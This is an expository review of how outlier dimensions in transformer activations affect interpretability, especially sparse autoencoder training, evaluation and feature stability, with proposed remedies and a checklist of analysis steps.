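Puccetti, Rogers and colleagues (2022), in *Outlier Dimensions that Disrupt Transformers are Driven by Frequency*, studied outlier dimensions in BERT, an older model that predicts masked words. Disabling outlier dimensions 308 and 381 cut BERT's accuracy on MNLI, a test of whether one sentence follows from another, from 84.5 to 58.4 percent. Disabling two random dimensions had no effect. The size of both outliers also correlated with how common the current token was in the training data, far more strongly than the size of random dimensions did.

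Storing frequency could explain why BERT needs dimension 381, but not why it needs dimension 308 in the late layers. Removing dimension 381 did the most damage in layers 4 to 6, where its correlation with frequency was highest. Removing dimension 308 raised the prediction loss most in the late layers, even though its correlation with frequency was strong in the early layers and weak in the late ones. Puccetti and colleagues also cite an earlier finding by Kovaleva and colleagues that BERT recovers fully if one removes the outliers before fine-tuning, so the model can learn to work without those coordinates.

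Token frequency plays a different role in newer models that predict the next token. Macocco, Graichen and colleagues (2025) examined the last layer of eight models in *Outlier dimensions favor frequent tokens in language models*. In Pythia-12B, setting 36 outlier dimensions out of 5,120 to zero lowered accuracy from 43.0 to 34.3 percent, while zeroing 36 random dimensions changed it by at most 0.1 percentage points. When they kept only the 36 outlier dimensions, accuracy was 4.7 percent and the model predicted "the" in about 15,000 of 50,000 contexts.

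The outliers in five of the eight models raise the scores of common tokens in this way, almost regardless of context. When Pythia-12B correctly predicts "States", its outlier dimensions still add about 5 to the score of "the", and the other dimensions have to outweigh this. A researcher can learn what these outlier dimensions do from the output weights they multiply. Their values at a given token are much less informative, because they act like a constant.

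The other three models show that importance and meaning can come apart in either direction:

- In StableLM-12B, deleting the outliers cut accuracy from 49.4 to 30.2 percent, but they favored no particular tokens.
- In OPT-13B and Gemma-9B, deleting them changed accuracy by less than half a point, although their values were just as extreme.

Without its outlier dimensions, BERT predicted common tokens more often, whereas most of the newer models predicted them less often. Macocco and colleagues suggest that the type of model and the way of selecting outliers may explain the difference. Whatever the explanation, the rule that outlier dimensions encode frequency is too simple to apply to a new model.

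In *Outlier Dimensions Encode Task-Specific Knowledge*, Rudman, Chen and Eickhoff (2023) present the best case for reading a single coordinate. They fine-tuned eight small models on five yes-or-no tasks, then replaced each model's classifier with a threshold on its highest-variance dimension. In GPT-2, this lost only 2.85 percent of the accuracy on average, and accuracy at identifying positive film reviews fell only from 91.77 to 91.69 percent. The average loss was 16 percent in BERT, 19 percent in RoBERTa and DistilBERT, and 13 percent in Pythia-70M. Another dimension sometimes worked where the highest-variance one failed. On one task, using BERT's fifth-largest outlier dimension lost only 0.56 percent.

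Fine-tuning makes the result harder to interpret. It trains the whole model to separate two classes, which can create one strong direction that many coordinates partly share. In that case, dimensions with higher variance should be more accurate, as Rudman and colleagues found, but they did not compare native dimensions with randomly rotated ones. Their result shows that one coordinate can hold the answer to a task the model has just learned, but not what that coordinate meant before fine-tuning or whether a random direction would have done worse.

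### Why results about MLP neurons do not carry over

Evidence for reading single units looks much stronger inside the MLP layers. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the units that Llama 3.1 8B uses to make verbs agree with their subjects. They ranked units by estimated effect on the choice of verb, kept the highest-ranked ones, and replaced the rest with their average values. About 200 MLP neurons were enough to reproduce the model's behavior almost perfectly, so neurons were about as efficient as SAE features.

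In the same study, Arora and colleagues compared neurons directly with residual coordinates by tracing circuits on both sides of the output matrix through which an MLP writes to the residual stream. Circuits made of output coordinates had to be about 100 times larger than circuits made of neurons, although both describe the same computation in the same layer. They hypothesize that the activation function privileges the neurons but not the outputs.

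The structure of the layer makes this plausible. Each neuron writes along its own learned direction, which can involve all 4,096 residual dimensions, so a few active neurons can change thousands of dimensions. Each dimension also sums contributions from 14,336 neurons per layer and from attention. De Varda and colleagues suggest that a residual dimension might inherit some meaning if it receives most of its input from a few neurons. This could explain the small advantage they measured, but they leave the question for future work.

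If the residual stream is rotated and the weights that read from and write to it are adjusted to match, the values of the residual dimensions change but neuron activations do not. A finding about a neuron therefore describes part of the model's computation, while a finding about a single residual dimension may depend on the axes that training happened to produce.

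## What outliers do to sparse autoencoders and how researchers handle them

A sparse autoencoder's training objective passes the rotation test, but it depends on the size of activations because it measures squared reconstruction error. Missing 1 percent of an activation of length 3,000 adds as much squared error as missing all of an activation of length 30. Outliers can therefore distort the autoencoder in any basis, even if researchers never examine individual coordinates.

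A large constant offset can leave many of a sparse autoencoder's features permanently inactive, and massive activations at a few tokens can make its scores misleading.

### Dead features

A feature is dead if it never activates. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, trained SAEs with identical settings on many models. Almost no features were dead on GPT-2, but 72 percent were on AlphaFold3, which predicts protein structures.

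They traced the difference to the average activation, μ. Before training, when the biases are zero, a feature with encoder direction w receives this input from a token x:

w·x = w·μ + w·(x − μ)

The input to a sparse autoencoder feature is the sum of a constant shift and a signal that varies between tokens. Suppose one dimension is always near 1,000, while the others vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1. A weight of 0.01 on the large dimension adds about 10 to the feature's input on every token, so the feature is always active. A weight of −0.01 subtracts about 10, so the feature never activates. Its weights then receive no gradient, and it can't learn a better direction.

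The balance between shift and signal depends on γ = ‖μ‖/‖σ‖, where σ lists the standard deviation of each dimension. Encoder directions start out random, so the shift has a standard deviation of about ‖μ‖/√d across features, and the signal has one of about ‖σ‖/√d. Among 100,000 tokens, the largest signal is about 4.26 standard deviations. A feature is dead if its shift is too negative for even that signal to overcome, which gives:

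share dead at the start = Φ(−4.26/γ)

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard Gaussian variable falls below z. The share is about 20 percent at γ = 5 and 39 percent at γ = 15. It can't exceed 50 percent, because half of all random directions have a positive shift.

This formula covers only features whose input is never positive. In a TopK SAE, a feature is also dead if it never ranks among the k largest on any token. With k = 64 and 8,192 features, the total share of dead features is roughly Φ(2.42 − 4.26/γ), or 94 percent at γ = 5 and 98 percent at γ = 15. AlphaFold3 has a γ of about 15, and about 98 percent of its SAE features were dead at the start.

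Simon and colleagues tested γ on 454 combinations of model and layer from language, vision, protein and genomic models. Its rank correlation with feature death at initialization was 0.82 when death meant never having a positive input and 0.89 when it meant never reaching the top k. The first formula overestimates death in some layers with heavy-tailed activations, where an occasional extreme signal activates a feature that the formula predicts to be dead.

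An SAE has a bias that can learn to subtract μ, but it learns slowly. In synthetic data with γ of 30 or more, 75 to 90 percent of features were still dead after two million training steps. Mean-centering, which subtracts μ from the outset, reduced the share of features that were dead at the start of training from 83 percent to near zero in ESM3, a protein model, and from 98 percent to under 5 percent in AlphaFold3. In ESM3, a centered SAE with 2,048 features also captured more known biological concepts than an uncentered one with 8,192 features (100 versus 73).

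The mean can be a poor center for the activations if a few tokens are extreme. In one layer of the language model ModernBERT, subtracting the mean raised the share of features that were dead at the start of training from 55 to 89 percent. Subtracting the geometric median instead, which is the point with the smallest total distance to all the activations, reduced that share to zero.

Dead features are a smaller problem for SAEs trained on language models than for those trained on protein or vision models. Simon and colleagues could train SAEs without dead features on every language model in their main comparison, and centering made little difference for GPT-2 and Pythia.

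### Misleading scores

A low γ doesn't rule out the second problem. GPT-2 has a γ below 1, but massive activations still distort its SAE scores. Centering doesn't help, because subtracting a constant leaves the variance unchanged. If 1 token in 100 has a value of 1,000 along some direction and the others have 0, the variance along that direction is 9,900. If all other directions together have a variance of 100, that direction accounts for 99 percent of the total variance and becomes the first principal component (PC1).

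Delisle and Tan (2026), in *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders*, found that PC1 held between 70 and 99.9 percent of the variance in the middle layers of ten language models. This affects the most common measure of an SAE's quality, the share of variance it explains. If w₁ is PC1's share of the variance, then:

total fraction missed = w₁ × (fraction missed along PC1) + (1 − w₁) × (fraction missed outside PC1)

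SAEs reconstruct PC1 almost perfectly, so the first term is close to zero. In Qwen-2.5-7B, PC1's share of the variance, w₁, is 99.888 percent, leaving 0.112 percent for everything else. The SAEs missed 33 percent of that remainder, but this is only 0.037 percent of the total variance, so they explained 99.96 percent. An SAE that reconstructed PC1 perfectly and missed everything else would still explain 99.89 percent.

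### Unstable features

Researchers also rank features by importance, measured as the rise in the model's loss when they set a feature to zero. In models with a dominant PC1, Delisle and Tan found that, contrary to expectation, the most important features were less likely than others to reappear in a second SAE trained from different random weights. They counted a feature as shared if its decoder direction had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with one in the second SAE. In GPT-2, an average of 47 of the 50 most important features had no match, compared with about 27 of 50 randomly chosen features.

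A TopK SAE can reconstruct an activation along PC1 from many different sets of features. Suppose PC1 is the direction (1, 0) and the SAE must reconstruct (10, 0). One feature along PC1 can do this with a latent of 10. Two features with directions (0.5, 0.87) and (0.5, −0.87) can also do it, with latents of 10 each, because their second coordinates cancel. In a space with thousands of dimensions, the parts that cancel can point in almost any direction, so each training run finds different features.

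Setting the second feature to zero leaves (5, 8.7) instead of (10, 0). Most of the error lies outside PC1, and the feature looks important because removing it leaves the part of the first feature outside PC1 uncancelled. To test this, Delisle and Tan removed only the part of each top-50 feature that lay outside PC1. In four models, this reproduced 88 to 100 percent of the damage from removing the whole feature.

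An L1 penalty discourages such combinations, because in the example the pair adds 20 to the penalty and the single feature adds 10. TopK limits only the number of active features. The table shows how many of the 50 most important features recur in another run, for TopK and four other types of SAE. BatchTopK shares its limit on active features across a batch of tokens, JumpReLU sets feature activations below a threshold to zero, and Gated SAEs compute which features are active separately from how strong they are.

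| Model | TopK | BatchTopK | JumpReLU | Gated | ReLU with L1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 6% | 33% | 32% | 47% | 97% |
| GPT-2 | 5.5% | 17.5% | 11.5% | 11% | 100% |
| Pythia-1.4B | 10% | 14% | 12% | 86% | 98.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 56% | 62% | 61% | 99% | 97% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 90% | 90% | 75% | 63% | 95% |

Only ReLU SAEs with an L1 penalty were stable in every model. Adding a small L1 penalty to TopK SAEs on GPT-2 raised the share from 6.4 to 94.9 percent, with almost no change in sparsity or reconstruction. The penalty did not fix the variance score, since the SAEs still missed only 0.5 percent of the total variance but 14 percent of the variance outside PC1. An L1 penalty also shrinks every active latent toward zero, which is one reason Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues preferred TopK in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* (2024).

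Part of the instability comes from how Delisle and Tan measured importance. When they replaced a feature's active values with other values that feature takes, instead of with zero, 83 percent of GPT-2's top features recurred, but only 27.5 percent of Pythia-1.4B's did. The features that jointly rebuild PC1 make up only about 1 percent of an SAE, and many other features fail to recur for different reasons. Delisle and Tan cite *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* (2026) for the finding that separate runs often learn different features but largely the same subspaces.

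### Comparing the remedies

| Remedy | What it fixes | Cost or limit |
|---|---|---|
| Leave out the first token | PC1's dominance, if massive activations occur only there | Fails on some models; the SAE doesn't cover that token |
| Center the activations | Dead features caused by a constant offset | Leaves PC1's share of the variance unchanged |
| Scale each token to the same length | Stops large tokens from dominating the score | Discards length; can worsen reconstruction in the original units |
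| Filter out tokens with extreme lengths | Keeps them out of training and scores | The SAE is unreliable on those tokens |
| Whiten (give all principal components equal variance) | PC1's dominance, and dead features caused by too few strong directions | Gives weak directions as much weight as strong ones |
| Train without PC1 and add it back | Unstable top features, and capacity spent on PC1 | Requires a new SAE; leaves PC1 unexplained |
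| Exclude PC1-aligned features afterwards | Unstable importance rankings | Leaves the variance score unchanged; may exclude real features |

The simplest remedy is to leave out the first token. This reduced the first principal component's (PC1's) share of the variance from 97 to 3 percent in Llama-3.1-8B, but only from 99.9 to 99.7 percent in Qwen-2.5-7B. The Llama result also depends on the beginning-of-sequence (BOS) token that its tokenizer normally adds. Without the BOS token, PC1 still accounted for 91 percent of the variance after Delisle and Tan left out the first token.

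Delisle and Tan compared several other remedies on Qwen-2.5-7B, using the same number of coefficients apart from the few needed to undo the normalization. A standard SAE missed 32 percent of the variance outside PC1. Whitening reduced this to 19.6 percent and training without PC1 to 20.2 percent, while per-token normalization raised it to 47 percent. But whitening also raised the total error to 2.4 times that of the standard SAE. An SAE trained on filtered activations failed badly on the extreme tokens excluded from its training, and did worse than the standard SAE even on ordinary tokens. On GPT-2, however, filtering slightly improved reconstruction of ordinary tokens.

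Whitening also helps when variance is concentrated in a few directions. In Evo1, a genomic model, 4 of 4,096 principal components hold 99 percent of the variance, so TopK selects the features aligned with them on nearly every token. Simon and colleagues found that with centering alone, 73 percent of features were still dead at the start of training, and that whitening reduced this to zero.

Training without PC1 works as follows:

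1. Estimate the average activation and PC1 from a sample.
2. Subtract the average and the component along PC1 from every activation.
3. Train the SAE on what remains.
4. Add the average and the original PC1 component to the SAE's output before passing it to the model.

As a result, the share of top features that recurred rose from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent in the affected models. When the SAE's reconstructions replaced Qwen's activations, the model's loss also rose 44 percent less than before. For the other models, the improvement was 1 to 11 percent.

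The benefits for interpretation were mixed. Delisle and Tan tried to switch a model's choice between "is" and "are" by editing five of the top features. On Pythia-1.4B, the success rate rose from 0 to 37.5 percent, but on Qwen it reached only 2 percent. Language models' descriptions of the top features became more accurate for GPT-2, Pythia and Qwen, but less accurate for Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B. Accuracy at classifying text from 20 features changed by less than one percentage point on average.

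Researchers who only want to find important features don't need to retrain an existing SAE. Delisle and Tan excluded every feature whose squared cosine similarity with PC1 was at least 0.01. This removed 0.7 to 3.9 percent of the active features, and 77.5 to 96 percent of the new top 50 features recurred. On Pythia-1.4B, the verb edits then succeeded 31.9 percent of the time, nearly as often as after retraining.

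Some researchers instead standardize the inputs to zero mean and unit variance, as in *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (2026). If each dimension is scaled separately, the SAE depends on the native axes and would fail the rotation test.

### What released dictionaries do

Developers of public SAEs handle outliers in different ways. *Gemma Scope* (2024), a collection for Gemma 2, leaves out BOS, end-of-sequence and padding tokens. It also scales all activations by a common factor during training and then builds that factor into the SAE's weights. *Llama Scope* (2024) and Gemma Scope 2, which covers Gemma 3, leave out the same kinds of token. *Qwen-Scope* (2026) filters out activations of extreme length, which its developers found most often at the first token in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B. For GPT-2, Gao and colleagues subtract the mean of each token's coordinates from its activation vector and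 scale the result to length 1.

Delisle and Tan compared the fraction missed outside PC1 with the total fraction missed in each collection to measure how much error the standard score obscures. A ratio of 1 means the two fractions are equal.

| Dictionary | Fraction missed outside PC1 ÷ total fraction missed |
|---|---|
| Llama Scope | 1.02 to 1.06 |
| Gemma Scope | 1.04 to 1.56 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | 1.35 to 2.20 |
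| OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs | 1.03 after normalization; 10.9 in the original units |
| Qwen-Scope | 4 to 220 on all tokens; 1.03 to 1.09 after filtering |

Anyone who uses a released SAE should therefore prepare activations the way its developers did. The Qwen-Scope SAEs reconstructed unfiltered activations from layer 7 of Qwen3-8B less accurately than if they had always predicted the average activation. The developers did not publish the length cutoff they used for filtering, but Delisle and Tan found that cutoffs of 5, 10 and 20 times the median length all removed the same 0.8 percent of activations in that layer.

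Newer papers still handle outliers in different ways. *ScopeSAE* (2026) divides each token's squared error by the squared length of its activation vector, so that tokens with large activations don't dominate training. *Inference and learning in sparse autoencoders as natural gradient flow* (2026) excludes BOS and padding tokens and reports results for raw and whitened activations separately.

### Deleting outliers from the running model

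All of these remedies change the analysis and can leave the model's own computation intact. Deleting an outlier while the model runs changes that computation, and later layers may depend on the outlier, as Su and colleagues found when they zeroed large values at the first token.

Delisle and Tan replaced the PC1 component with its average in eight models as they ran. The loss rose from 2.60 to 4.61 in Llama-3.1-8B and from 2.58 to 8.44 in Qwen-2.5-7B, while deleting random directions changed it by at most about 0.01. They then used the average for each token position instead. Llama's loss returned to 2.60, so what it uses from PC1 seems to depend almost entirely on position. Qwen's loss fell only to 4.44, so its PC1 must also carry information that varies between tokens at the same position.

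### Cosine similarity

Outliers also distort comparisons that don't involve an SAE. Timkey and van Schijndel (2021) showed in *All Bark and No Bite* that a few dimensions can dominate the cosine similarity between a model's representations of words. Researchers usually correct for this by standardizing each dimension, which means subtracting its mean and dividing by its standard deviation.

Suppose three dimensions have means of 100, 0 and 0 and standard deviations of 10, 1 and 1. Two tokens have activations (110, 2, 0) and (110, 0, 2).

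- The raw cosine similarity is 0.9997.
- After centering, the vectors are (10, 2, 0) and (10, 0, 2), and the similarity is 0.96.
- After standardizing, they are (1, 2, 0) and (1, 0, 2), and the similarity is 0.2.

Subtracting the mean corrects for a constant offset, but not for an outlier dimension that varies. Standardizing each dimension before computing similarity handles the variation, but the result then depends on the native axes, as it does for an SAE trained on standardized inputs. Removing the first principal component or whitening the activations before the comparison avoids this dependence.

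### Whether PC1-aligned features are real

Setting PC1 aside could discard something the model represents. Sun, Stolfo and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* that latents active on a large share of tokens often reflect real structure in the model. In Gemma Scope, they found pairs of these latents that point in opposite directions along PC1. An SAE needs two latents to represent both positive and negative values along one direction, because its latents are never negative.

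Delisle and Tan's results are compatible with this. Features with a squared cosine similarity to PC1 of at least 0.6 recurred in every run of the models that had them. The unstable features were only partly aligned, and at most 2.6 percent of those recurred. But partial alignment doesn't prove that a feature is an artifact. With the L1 penalty on GPT-2, the number of partly aligned features rose from 65 to about 1,300, and 72 percent of them recurred. Excluding them all would have removed many reproducible features, so recurrence is a better test than alignment alone.

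A reproducible feature can still carry little information about the text. In Pythia-1.4B, an activation's PC1 component correlates almost perfectly with its length. Across eight models, classifiers that used only PC1 averaged 38 to 40 percent accuracy on four text tasks, compared with 79 to 86 percent for the full vector. Removing PC1 from the full vector changed accuracy by less than 0.2 points. PC1 therefore seems to be a real direction that models need, though it contains little information about the content of these texts.

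### An order of checks for a new model

1. Measure activation lengths and PC1's share of the variance in each layer of interest. Repeat this without the first token and other special tokens, using the same tokenizer settings as in later work.
2. Compute γ after normalizing each token, so that differences in length don't hide a constant offset. If γ is high, start the SAE's bias at the geometric median. If a few directions still hold nearly all the variance, try whitening.
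3. If leaving out special tokens ends PC1's dominance, leave them out. Otherwise, train without PC1 and add it back.
4. Report the fraction of variance missed outside PC1 alongside the total, and the model's loss when it runs on the reconstructions.
5. Train a second SAE from a different random start, and check that the features of interest recur before interpreting them.
6. Before drawing conclusions from deleting a direction in the running model, compare the result with replacing its value by the average for each position.
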